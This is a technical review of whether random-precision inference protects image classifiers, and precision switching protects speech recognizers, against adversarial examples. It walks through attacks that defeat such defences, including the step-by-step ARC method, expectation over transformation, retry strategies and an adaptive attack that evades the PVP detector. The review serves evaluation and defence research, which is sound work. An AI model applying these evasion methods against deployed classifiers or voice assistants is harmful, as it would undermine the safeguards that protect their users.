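The next table shows the estimated energy use and expected accuracy of each setting. The energy estimates assume that the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the bit width, and they ignore memory traffic. The expected accuracy comes from the formula above, with D = 51% and T = 66.3% for every range.

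| Widths | Chance of a match | Average width | Multiplication energy, relative to 4 bits | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–16 bits | 7.7% | 10 bits | 7.1 | 65% |
| 4–12 bits | 11.1% | 8 bits | 4.4 | 65% |
| 4–8 bits | 20% | 6 bits | 2.4 | 63% |
| 4 bits only | 100% | 4 bits | 1 | 51% |

On these assumptions, five widths give most of the gain, and adding the other eight triples the energy for about two more points. If a wider range helps much more than that in practice, rarer matches can't fully explain it, and attacks must also transfer less well to the added widths. The estimate for 4 bits is probably too high, because white-box attacks work better at low precision.

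The energy savings don't extend to memory, because a device that sometimes runs at 16 bits has to store the weights at 16 bits or more. That takes at least four times as much space as a network that always runs at 4 bits.

### The proposed chip

Most processors can't switch freely among 13 widths. Existing designs that can change precision generally take one of two approaches. Bit-serial chips such as Stripes process numbers one bit at a time, which works for any width but produces less output for a given chip area. Bit Fusion joins 2-bit multipliers into larger ones. It is faster at low precision but needs four passes for anything above 8 bits.

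Fu and colleagues designed the 2-in-1 Accelerator to combine the two by arranging many bit-serial units side by side so that they share a multiplication. They also use a search program to choose how each layer's data moves through the chip. The program starts from a varied set of schedules, keeps the best 30%, and combines and alters those to create new ones.

The results come from a simulator based on a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Across six networks and widths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits, the design processed 1.41 to 2.88 times as many images per second as Bit Fusion and 1.15 to 4.59 times as many as Stripes. For ResNet-50 at 4 bits, the new multiplier made the design 2.25 times as fast as Bit Fusion, and the search program increased that speed by a further factor of 1.28. The design was up to 7.58 times as energy-efficient as the earlier ones.

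The design was also up to 36.5 times as fast as DNNGuard, a chip that runs a second network to detect adversarial inputs. Much of that advantage presumably comes from using fewer bits and not running a detector. These figures show that the hardware would be efficient at several precisions, but they don't measure robustness.

### Tests by other groups

No independent group seems to have repeated the PGD and AutoAttack tests, even though the code for *Double-Win Quant*, the paper that introduced the method, is public. The 2-in-1 Accelerator results come from the same research group, so they aren't an independent check.

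*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* lists Double-Win Quant as strong against small changes to all pixels and weak against adversarial patches, but tests it only against patches. On ImageNet, LAVAN patches fooled a ResNet-34 with this defence 86.7% of the time at 32 bits and 61.2% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues later added two more attacks on CIFAR-10. GAP succeeded 74% to 85% of the time and PatchAttack 78% to 90%, depending on the bit width.

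These experiments may not have tested random precision inference. Both papers report a separate success rate for each bit width, but a device that picks its width at random has one overall rate. The researchers may have trained the network with random precision and then run it at a fixed width, which would leave out the part of the defence that is supposed to stop transferred attacks.

The bit-width labels are also inconsistent. For Double-Win Quant under LAVAN, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* gives success rates of 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and 71.3% on ImageNet at 8 bits. The later paper gives the same rates for 5 bits.

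## Does the gain survive an attacker who plans for mixed or random precision?

Most of the measured robustness of random precision inference comes from cases where the attack is built for one bit width and the network runs at another. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for one change to the image that works at many widths. Such attacks have defeated a vote among three precisions and several defences that pick a network at random, but the published tests of random precision include only a simple version of them.

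### A vote among three precisions

In EMPIR, a defence that Sen and colleagues proposed in 2020, three networks with the same layout but separately trained weights classify each image by majority vote. For CIFAR-10, one network runs at full precision, one has 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one has 2-bit weights and activations. Sen and colleagues wanted to combine the clean accuracy of full precision with the robustness that earlier papers had reported for low precision, though much of that robustness came from masked gradients. The three networks together need less than 25% more computation and memory than the full-precision network alone.

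The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM, BIM and PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.1, or about 26 of the 255 brightness steps, and BIM and PGD ran for 40 iterations.

| Attack | Full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54% | 72.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM | 10.28% | 20.45% |
| BIM | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD | 10.69% | 13.55% |

Under PGD, EMPIR's vote was less than three percentage points more accurate than the single network, and not much better than guessing among ten classes. The larger gains, under other attacks, show two warning signs of masked gradients. FGSM caused more errors than BIM, although FGSM takes one step and BIM took 40. EMPIR also classified almost half the images correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

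A vote has no gradient, so the attacks followed the average gradient of the networks that voted for the winning class. A network that votes for another class drops out of this average, so later steps of the attack may return its vote to the correct class.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke EMPIR along with twelve other defences. They averaged the class probabilities of all three networks and ran PGD on the loss of the result:

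L(x, y) = −log( (f₁(x)[y] + f₂(x)[y] + f₃(x)[y]) / 3 )

After 100 steps, accuracy was 1.5% with a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget in the original tests.

Tramèr and colleagues knew that this loss didn't match the vote. Any two networks that agree decide the result, however confident the third is, so an attacker could in principle maximise the loss and still fail. They tried it because it was the simplest option, and it worked. None of the three networks had any adversarial training, so each was probably easy to fool by itself.

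Bernhard and colleagues tested a similar ensemble that can refuse to answer. It contains a full-precision network and four fully quantized ones, at 1 to 4 bits, and answers only if at least four of the five agree on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN. It answered on 87% of the clean images in each dataset, and 90% of its CIFAR-10 answers and 98% of its SVHN answers were correct.

The ensemble did much worse on BIM examples made on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network. It gave an answer for 65% of them and a wrong answer for 56%, so about six in seven answers were wrong. On SVHN it rejected or correctly classified more than 80% of such examples. In all these tests the attacker targeted one network and relied on transfer to the others. Bernhard and colleagues concede that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements it.

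### Attacking the average of all widths

The standard attack on a network that makes random choices is expectation over transformation. According to Tramèr and colleagues, its inventors designed it for inputs that a random transformation changes before they reach the classifier. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

Here r stands for the network's random choices and n for the number of draws. The attacker then uses the averaged gradient in PGD or any other gradient-based attack.

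Random precision inference chooses among only 13 widths, from 4 to 16 bits, so the attacker can run the network at every width and compute the exact average instead of sampling. Each step then takes 13 times the computation of an ordinary one.

Fu and colleagues tested such an attack, E-PGD, which averages the network's outputs over all the widths and crafts the image against that average. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it left the random-precision network with 60.14% accuracy after 20 steps, compared with 51.17% for the full-precision baseline under ordinary PGD. Accounting for all the widths thus reduced the gain on CIFAR-10 from 14 points to 9. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 37.58% and 27.97%. Running the attack for 100 steps changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

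Nine points would still be a useful gain, but E-PGD is unlikely to be close to the worst case. AutoAttack, which isn't designed for changing precision, left the same network with 54.56% accuracy, almost six points less than E-PGD did. Even if repeated random draws explain part of that difference, an attack designed for random precision should do at least as well as one that isn't. An obvious improvement to E-PGD would be to use AutoAttack's loss and step sizes on the outputs of all 13 widths.

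### The gradient-free test

Fu and colleagues also ran Bandits, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss by querying the network with slightly altered images. Random precision again did better than the baseline, and they take this as evidence against masked gradients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two budgets:

| Network | Precision | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Points lost to the larger budget |
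|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Full | 59.75% | 46.04% | 13.7 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Random | 71.75% | 70.52% | 1.2 |
| WideResNet-32 | Full | 63.49% | 49.77% | 13.7 |
| WideResNet-32 | Random | 68.50% | 67.01% | 1.5 |

Increasing the perturbation budget by half lowered the accuracy of the full-precision networks by almost 14 points and barely changed that of the random-precision ones. An attack that barely improves with a larger budget is one of the usual signs of masked gradients, though Fu and colleagues write that their defence shows none of them. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the random-precision PreActResNet-18 to 35.83% at 12/255. The 70.52% accuracy under Bandits is therefore a poor indication of how many adversarial examples exist.

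One likely cause is noise in the slope estimate. The attacker compares the loss at two nearby images, but if the network draws a new width for each query, the change in width also affects the difference in loss. If the small change to the image alters the loss by 0.01 and switching widths typically alters it by 0.1, the noise is ten times as large as the signal, and the attacker must average about 100 comparisons to make them equal. An attack with a fixed number of queries will mostly follow noise, whatever its budget.

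Alternatively, the attack may have used one randomly chosen width throughout, in which case the result again shows poor transfer between widths. Under either explanation, it remains unknown whether one change to the input can fool most of the widths. Giving Bandits the averaged output of all 13 widths for each query would remove the noise and test this directly.

Larger perturbations can also raise accuracy with other random defences. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested a defence that adds noise to a network's internal features. Accuracy usually fell as the attack's perturbations grew, but with one query-based attack on a VGG19 network, it rose from 89.6% to 91.4%. The paper attributes such cases to larger perturbations making the attack's approximations less accurate.

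### Why a higher average loss can fool fewer networks

E-PGD has another weakness that more steps can't fix. It tries to make the averaged output as wrong as possible, but the defender's accuracy depends on how many widths the image fools. A change to the image can make the averaged output more wrong without fooling more widths.

In a simple example, the defender picks one of two classifiers with equal probability. For an input of the positive class, their scores are 1 + δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the attacker's changes to two input values. The attack fools a classifier if that classifier's score is below zero. Each classifier's loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), and the ℓ2 norm of (δ₁, δ₂) can be at most 1.2.

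| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | First score | Second score | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 100% |
| (−1.20, 0) | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.556 | 50% |
| (−0.85, −0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.620 | 100% |

Spending the whole budget on one input fools one of the two classifiers and halves the expected accuracy. Splitting the budget equally fools neither classifier but produces a higher average loss. An attacker who maximises the average loss therefore chooses the equal split and wrongly concludes that the defence is perfectly robust.

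Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that this can happen to PGD on the average loss whenever the defence draws from linear classifiers. The gradient of the average loss is

−y · Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ

where y is the true class (+1 or −1), αᵢ is the chance of drawing classifier i, wᵢ is its weight vector, and λᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its current score. At each step, the attack therefore behaves exactly like ordinary PGD on an imaginary classifier whose weights are a mixture of the real ones. Fooling the imaginary classifier needn't fool any of the real ones, so the attack can miss an adversarial example even when one exists.

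The size of the problem depends on how well the gradients agree. Suppose that K linear classifiers have equally steep scores and that every pair of gradients has the same cosine similarity c. A step of fixed ℓ2 length in the average direction then lowers each score by

√((1 + (K − 1) · c) / K)

times as much as a step aimed at that classifier alone. With 13 widths, this is 28% at c = 0, 73% at c = 0.5 and 95% at c = 0.9.

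Fu and colleagues do not report cosine similarities for their network. Averaging the loss across bit widths would work well if the widths differed only in rounding, but the separate normalization parameters may make the gradients differ more. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training methods that make gradients differ can inflate the accuracy measured with an averaged loss, and random-precision training is designed to make attacks at different widths as different as possible.

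### An attack that counts fooled networks

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an alternative called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers). It works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, and order the networks from most to least likely to be drawn.
2. Approximate the first network's scores by straight lines near the current image and find its nearest decision boundary. The distance to the boundary with another class is the lead over that class divided by the size of the lead's gradient.
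3. Add a push towards that boundary to the current change. Make the push strong enough to cross the boundary if one step can reach it, then scale the combined change to the step size.
4. Run every network on the new image and add up the draw probabilities of those that are still correct. Keep the new change only if this total has not risen.
5. Do the same for the remaining networks in turn, then begin another round from the new image, always staying within the budget.

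In the example with two classifiers, ARC would first push δ₁ to −1.20, find that expected accuracy had dropped to 50%, and keep the change. For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, if every classifier is right on the clean input. They don't prove that it finds the most damaging one, and the guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks.

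Their main target was a defence by Pinot and colleagues that draws from two networks. The first has ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains only on examples that fool the first. The device picks the first about 90% of the time. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Architecture | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, averaged loss | Random pair, ARC |
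|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Randomization seemed to add 9 to 15 points under the averaged loss, but under ARC the pair was 3 to 6 points worse than the single network. The ResNet-18 row is worryingly close to the E-PGD result for random precision, where a similar network went from 51% to 60%.

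Adding a random start and ten restarts made the averaged attack on ResNet-20 slightly weaker, raising the pair's measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%. The restarts found images with a higher average loss, but those images fooled the networks less often.

This defence differs from random-precision training, in which every width trains on attacks against itself. The second network in the pair had almost no robustness of its own, so an attacker who targeted it could nearly always succeed when it was drawn. If it contributed nothing, the pair's accuracy would be 90% of the first network's, or 41% to 47% depending on the architecture. The ARC results are within two points of those values.

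DVERGE is a closer parallel, because the case for it also rested on adversarial examples transferring poorly between networks. It trains several networks to have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three of its ResNet-20 networks and found that each kept about 87% accuracy on PGD examples made on the others, but 0% on examples made on itself. If attacker and defender each pick a network at random, the transfer-matrix formula gives an expected accuracy of 58%. Accuracy was 43.36% under an attack on the averaged loss and 14.88% under ARC.

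Networks can have an almost ideal transfer matrix and still share adversarial examples that fool nearly all of them. PGD on one network doesn't find these examples because its loss doesn't depend on whether the other networks are fooled. The transfer tests on random precision would also miss such examples.

No published test appears to have used ARC, or any other attack that counts fooled networks, against random precision inference. Such a test would take fairly little compute. An evaluator could treat the 13 widths as 13 equally likely networks, use the straight-through estimator for the gradients, and record how many widths each final image fools. That count divided by 13 is the exact expected error for the image, so the test needs no random draws. The closest evidence comes from speech recognition, where *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker can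 bypass a defence based partly on changing precision, though only by adding audible noise.

### What a random draw can add

Even without that test, we can bound the true accuracy from above and below. Let a_q be the true robust accuracy at width q when the attacker knows the device will use that width. For a given image, let n(δ) be the number of widths at which the change δ fools the network. If the K widths are equally likely, the expected error on that image is n(δ)/K, so the attacker looks for the δ that maximizes n(δ).

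That number can't be larger than the number of widths that the attacker could fool separately, using a different δ for each. Averaging over all images gives

true accuracy of the random draw ≥ (1/K) · Σ_q a_q

Drawing the bit width at random gives the same robustness as the average over the individual widths if, on every image, a single perturbation fools every width that can be fooled. Otherwise the random draw is more robust than that average, and it can be more robust than every individual width.

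Suppose that each of 13 widths is vulnerable on the same half of the images:

| Widths that the best single change fools | True accuracy of the random draw |
|---|---|
| 13 | 50% |
| 9 | 65% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 1 | 96% |

E-PGD lowered accuracy by 22 points from a clean accuracy of 82.16%. A white-box attack on the full-precision baseline lowered accuracy by 31 points. If a white-box attack on any one width would do the same, a rough estimate is that E-PGD fooled about nine of the 13 widths on the vulnerable images. An attack that fooled all 13 would remove the whole gain.

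The guaranteed minimum could also be lower than the baseline, because white-box attacks do more damage at low widths. If accuracy under white-box attack averaged 45% over the widths, random precision would guarantee only that much, six points less than the full-precision network with ordinary adversarial training. A complete set of white-box results under a strong attack would at least establish this minimum, but Fu and colleagues don't give one.

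Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when randomizing between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under the worst attack, and let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. Randomizing beats the better classifier only if

P > |η₁ − η₂|

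and the best choice is then to draw each half the time, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. With error rates of 50% and 55%, P has to exceed 5%. If it is 20%, the error rate falls to 42.5%. If it is 4%, the defender should always use the first classifier.

The condition makes it risky to add a weak width to the list just to make the attacker's guess harder. With two widths, it also gives a defender little reason to draw one more often than the other, although Fu and colleagues suggest that a defender could draw the more robust widths more often. With three or more classifiers, the best odds can be uneven.

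Dbouk and Shanbhag show that a random draw from any number of classifiers can't have a higher error rate than the worst member. Averaging the members' scores doesn't guarantee this, and they construct two classifiers whose average is easier to fool than either of them. They also show that the random draw's error rate can't be lower than the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the kth lowest error rate among the members. For 13 equally vulnerable widths, that limit is a thirteenth of the error rate of one width, as in the last row of the table above.

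Actual networks come nowhere near that limit. The follow-up paper proposes a training method called BARRE, which adds networks one at a time and trains each on attacks against the whole random ensemble. For comparison, it also tests networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of ARC with a budget of 8/255:

| Architecture | Networks in the ensemble | One network | Random draw, independent training | Random draw, BARRE |
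|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Randomization does help here, by 3 to 5 points. The five independently trained ResNet-20 networks each had between 41.9% and 42.3% accuracy, so choosing among them at random was more robust than using any one alone. However, each network has its own full set of weights, which takes four or five times the storage. BARRE runs only one network per image, yet it nearly matched the accuracy of a conventional ensemble that averages all its members (52.13% against 52.15% with four ResNet-18 networks).

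These results suggest how much of the gain from random precision might survive. On the independent ResNet-20 networks, one shared change did about 88% of the damage that separate attacks on each network would have done. If the same percentage held for 13 widths that each have 51% accuracy when attacked alone, the random-precision network would have about 55% accuracy, a gain of about 4 points. Widths that share weights probably have more weaknesses in common than separate networks do, which would make the gain smaller, but having 13 versions instead of five could make it larger.

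### How random 13 widths are

An attacker may not need to average over all 13 widths. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested five defences that other researchers had broken with expectation over transformation. These defences add randomness in different ways, for example by resizing the image or switching off some activations. With suitable step sizes and enough steps, ordinary PGD with one random draw per step broke all five, with success rates of 96% to 100%.

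An attack with many steps already averages over the random draws. Steps that suit only one draw tend to cancel out, while directions that help on most draws accumulate. Averaging over several draws at each step made a difference only when the defence was very random. Against strong random noise in the image, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

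A choice among 13 similar widths is probably closer to the weakly random defences. An attacker could draw a new width at each step, much as the Quantization Aware Attack of Yang and colleagues alternates between rounded and full-precision activations. This attacker could take 260 steps with the computation that E-PGD needs for 20.

Gao and colleagues identify a second limitation, which applies even to strongly random defences. To stay accurate on clean images, the network has to learn to give the same answer for every random draw. If it does, the attacker can ignore the randomness. In their tests of a defence that combines several random image transformations, further training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% and attack success to almost 100%. They prove this trade-off for a simple classification problem with added noise.

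Random precision faces the same trade-off, since its training teaches the network to classify correctly at every width. Gao and colleagues recommend, as one way to escape the trade-off, a defence whose random choices change the answer only on attacked images. Random precision seems to achieve this against attacks on a single width, because PreActResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy while those attacks transferred poorly to other widths. An ARC test would measure whether it also does so against a perturbation optimised for many widths.

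### How retries help the attacker

All these accuracies assume that the attacker has one try. If a device draws a new width each time it sees an image, the attacker can submit the same image again. When the image fools n of the 13 widths, the chance of at least one success in t tries is

1 − (1 − n/13)^t

| Widths fooled | 1 try | 3 tries | 13 tries | 26 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 13 | 8% | 21% | 65% | 88% |
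| 3 of 13 | 23% | 54% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 9 of 13 | 69% | 97% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

An image that works at only one width therefore succeeds about 65% of the time within 13 tries, even without a clever attack. On a device with a fixed precision, the image would either succeed on the first try or never. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calls this advantage of repeated queries the "Nag Factor". Deterministic versions of the random defences it tests were no less robust, so the robustness didn't come from the randomness.

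A defender can compute the bit width from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same width, but an attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by a single brightness step. Limiting the number of attempts works better where the device can recognise them, as when a phone locks after several failed face scans. A camera that processes many frames per second gives the attacker new draws automatically.

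Such a camera could take a majority vote over the frames. This would stop an image that fools only one or three widths, but an image that fools nine of the 13 would succeed almost every time. The vote would also remove the uncertainty that random precision relies on, so the attacker would have to fool more than half of a known set of precisions, much as with EMPIR.

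## Do speech and language models show the same effects?

Attacks on speech recognizers also lose much of their effect when the numerical format changes, and here too an attacker who plans for the change can overcome it. Matías Pizarro and colleagues tested both effects in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, which switches a trained speech recognizer among three floating-point formats. For language models, only a few small studies are relevant, and most of them don't measure whether attacks transfer between precisions.

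### How the floating-point formats differ

The quantizers in the image studies mostly round to evenly spaced levels. A floating-point format stores each number as a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that supplies the digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the number's size. Full-precision models use FP32, a 32-bit format. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and fraction (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*).

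| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | Largest value | 1.003 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.00300 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 | 1.00293 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000 |

BF16 covers the same range as FP32 but keeps fewer digits than FP16. Its rounding error can reach about 0.4% of the number, eight times the maximum for FP16.

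Pizarro and colleagues changed the numerical format only for the calculations and left the stored weights alone. Their versions therefore share all parameters, whereas Fu and colleagues' versions had separate normalization parameters for each bit width. If an attack made on one version in the Pizarro study works less well on another, the difference in arithmetic must be the cause.

The speech experiments used 18 recognizers. Four architectures were trained on English, and two of them also on German, once in each of three formats. CTC is a pretrained audio encoder named after the loss used to train it. Seq2seq combines convolutional and recurrent layers with attention, Transformer uses attention throughout, and Whisper is a pretrained system from OpenAI.

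Changing the format mostly didn't affect accuracy on clean speech. The word error rate is the number of words that a transcript adds, drops or gets wrong, divided by the length of the reference text. The English CTC model trained in FP32 had a word error rate of 2.04% in FP32 and 2.05% in BF16. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that a change of format doesn't degrade accuracy, but the error rate of their FP16-trained seq2seq model on clear English recordings rose from 2.9% in FP16 to 5.8% in BF16.

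### How much of an attack is left

The attacker in these tests tries to make the recognizer output a specific sentence. A speech version of the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the faintest noise that does this. A second, "psychoacoustic" attack starts with that noise and reshapes it so that the speech masks it for human listeners. Pizarro and colleagues ran both attacks for 4,000 steps on 100 English recordings, each with its own target sentence.

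The table shows the Carlini-Wagner attack on the English models trained in FP32. Error rates are measured against the attacker's target sentence, so a high rate is good for the defender. A sentence counts as missed if the transcript differs from the target by even one word. Every attack succeeded fully in FP32, the precision used to create it.

| Model | Sentences missed, FP16 | Words wrong, FP16 | Sentences missed, BF16 | Words wrong, BF16 | Sentences missed, random format |
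|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 28% | 6% | 83% | 26% | 39% |
| Seq2seq | 48% | 22% | 77% | 34% | 41% |
| Transformer | 35% | 25% | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| Whisper | 72% | 79% | 61% | 66% | 44% |

A transcript can miss the attacker's target sentence and still be wrong. In BF16, the CTC model missed 83% of the target sentences, but its word error rate against them was only 26%, so most of the attacker's words were still there. If the target is "open the front door", "open the front doors" counts as a miss, but a voice assistant might well obey it. On Whisper, the transcripts that missed kept almost nothing of the target. Pizarro and colleagues don't report how close the transcripts came to what the speaker said, so it is unclear how often changing the format restores the right text.

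Choosing the numerical format at random protects less than the transfer figures suggest. With three formats, the chosen format matches the attacker's a third of the time, so if the attack always works in its own format, the defence can stop at most two thirds of attempts. Across the 12 English models, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed between 28% and 66% of its targets when the format was chosen at random. An attacker who can replay the recording has about a 70% chance of at least one match in three tries.

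Attacks usually carried over better between FP32 and FP16 than between either of them and BF16. For example, attacks made on the FP16-trained CTC model missed 15% of their targets in FP32 and 83% in BF16. This fits the rounding errors, which are much smaller in FP16 than in BF16. On Whisper, however, attacks made in FP32 did worse in FP16 than in BF16.

Pizarro and colleagues found that models trained in BF16 tended to resist mismatched attacks best. They suggest that noise tuned to BF16's coarse spacing becomes unstable on a finer grid. Their figures also point to a simpler cause, how far the attack overshoots. Of the two attacks, the one with louder noise transferred better to both other formats on 10 of the 12 English models. On the FP32-trained Transformer, the psychoacoustic noise was 3.6 decibels louder than the Carlini-Wagner noise, and it missed 7% of targets in FP16, compared with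 35% for Carlini-Wagner. An attack designed to find the faintest noise that works overshoots very little, as DeepFool does on images.

Such attacks can also transfer poorly for reasons unrelated to precision. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites an earlier finding that they failed to transfer even between copies of one recognizer that differed only in their random training seed. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that attacks with more specific targets are harder to transfer. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, whereas there are about 10²⁶ sequences of five English words. The speech results are therefore hard to compare with the image results, where any wrong label usually counts as a success. Pizarro and colleagues didn't test attacks for which any wrong transcript would count as a success.

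### Comparing transcripts to detect an attack

The instability can also serve as an alarm. Pizarro and colleagues run the recognizer in all three formats and average the word error rates between the transcripts:

D(x) = [WER(FP32, FP16) + WER(FP32, BF16) + WER(FP16, BF16)] / 3

Suppose FP32 and FP16 both give "turn off the alarm" and BF16 gives "turn on the arm". FP32 and FP16 agree, and BF16 differs from each of them in two words out of four, so D is (0 + 50 + 50)/3 = 33%. The detector fits a normal distribution to the scores of clean recordings and flags any recording whose score is too far from the clean scores.

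The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures detection. It is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table compares the method with three existing detectors on English speech, with both attacks pooled. Each range covers the three training formats.

| Model | PVP | Noise Flooding | Temporal Dependency | DistriBlock |
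|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| Seq2seq | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

Noise Flooding measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript. Temporal Dependency compares the transcript of a short segment with that of the whole recording. DistriBlock, an earlier detector by Pizarro and two colleagues, measures the uncertainty in the recognizer's output. It beat the transcript comparison on 10 of the 12 models and tied on one.

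The transcript comparison needs only the text, while DistriBlock needs the probabilities for every output token, which a commercial service may not provide. The comparison took 0.08 seconds per recording, and Noise Flooding took 7.36. Another alternative, Temporal Dependency, failed altogether on recordings of one or two words.

The detector can catch only attacks that transfer badly between formats. On the Transformer, the psychoacoustic attack transferred well, and the detector scored just 0.63 to 0.64 against it. An attack that produced the same sentence in all three formats would score zero, the same as a clean recording with three identical transcripts.

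### An attack on all three formats

An attacker can aim for that directly. Pizarro and colleagues optimized one perturbation over all the formats at once:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ + c · average over formats p of L(f_p(x + δ), y_target)

The attack is expectation over transformation with only three cases. On the three German CTC models, it produced the exact target sentence every time. The detector's score fell from 0.86–0.94 to 0.47–0.48, which is no better than guessing. The transcripts must therefore have agreed across formats, so choosing the format at random would not have stopped the attack either.

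The adaptive attack defeated the precision defence with only about 1 to 2.4 decibels more noise than the ordinary attack. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the added noise is fainter relative to the speech, was 19 to 20 decibels for the ordinary attack on these models and 17.4 to 18.8 for the adaptive one.

Pizarro and colleagues then combined the method with DistriBlock. DistriBlock computes the entropy of the recognizer's probabilities at each step of the transcript and averages it over the recording. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many outputs. One combination uses this average with the transcript score D, and the other uses the average entropy in each of the three formats. The adaptive attack in each row of the table was designed to evade that row's detector.

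| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Signal-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript comparison | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Entropy and transcript comparison | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy in all three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

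Both combinations scored lower than DistriBlock alone at automatically detecting adaptive attacks, but they made the attacker add more noise. At 0 decibels, the noise is about as strong as the speech, and anyone listening would notice it.

That protection depends on someone hearing the noise, so it does little for a device that obeys commands in an empty room. Pizarro and colleagues also report no listening test. The adaptive attack ran for 1,000 steps, a quarter as many as the ordinary attack, so a longer search might find fainter noise.

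### Why the same detector would not suit language models

The transcript comparison works because clean speech gives nearly the same text in every format. Language models' output varies much more between formats. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on ordinary maths and programming prompts, always taking the most likely next token. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of the outputs differed between BF16 and FP16. A detector that flagged every difference would raise a false alarm on about half the prompts or more.

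A format change alters a language model's next token when the gap between the two highest scores is smaller than the difference in rounding error. This resembles the overshoot condition for adversarial examples. In one small model, the median gap was about 0.00001 for the outputs that diverged and 5.9 for those that agreed. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one changed token can alter everything after it.

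A language model's outputs can differ between system configurations even when the numerical format stays the same. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to maths problems diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

A detector for language models would have to compare what the outputs mean or do. In tests by Du and colleagues, only 26% of one model's programs were identical in BF16 and FP16, but 98% gave the same result when run. Conversational answers can't be checked by running them, so a detector would need another way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

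### Whether attacks on language models carry over

The most detailed numbers come from small text classifiers. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT and DistilBERT models that label the sentiment or emotion of a sentence. Three attacks replaced words with near-synonyms until the model got the label wrong. The researchers then gave the same altered sentences to the original models and to 8-bit copies.

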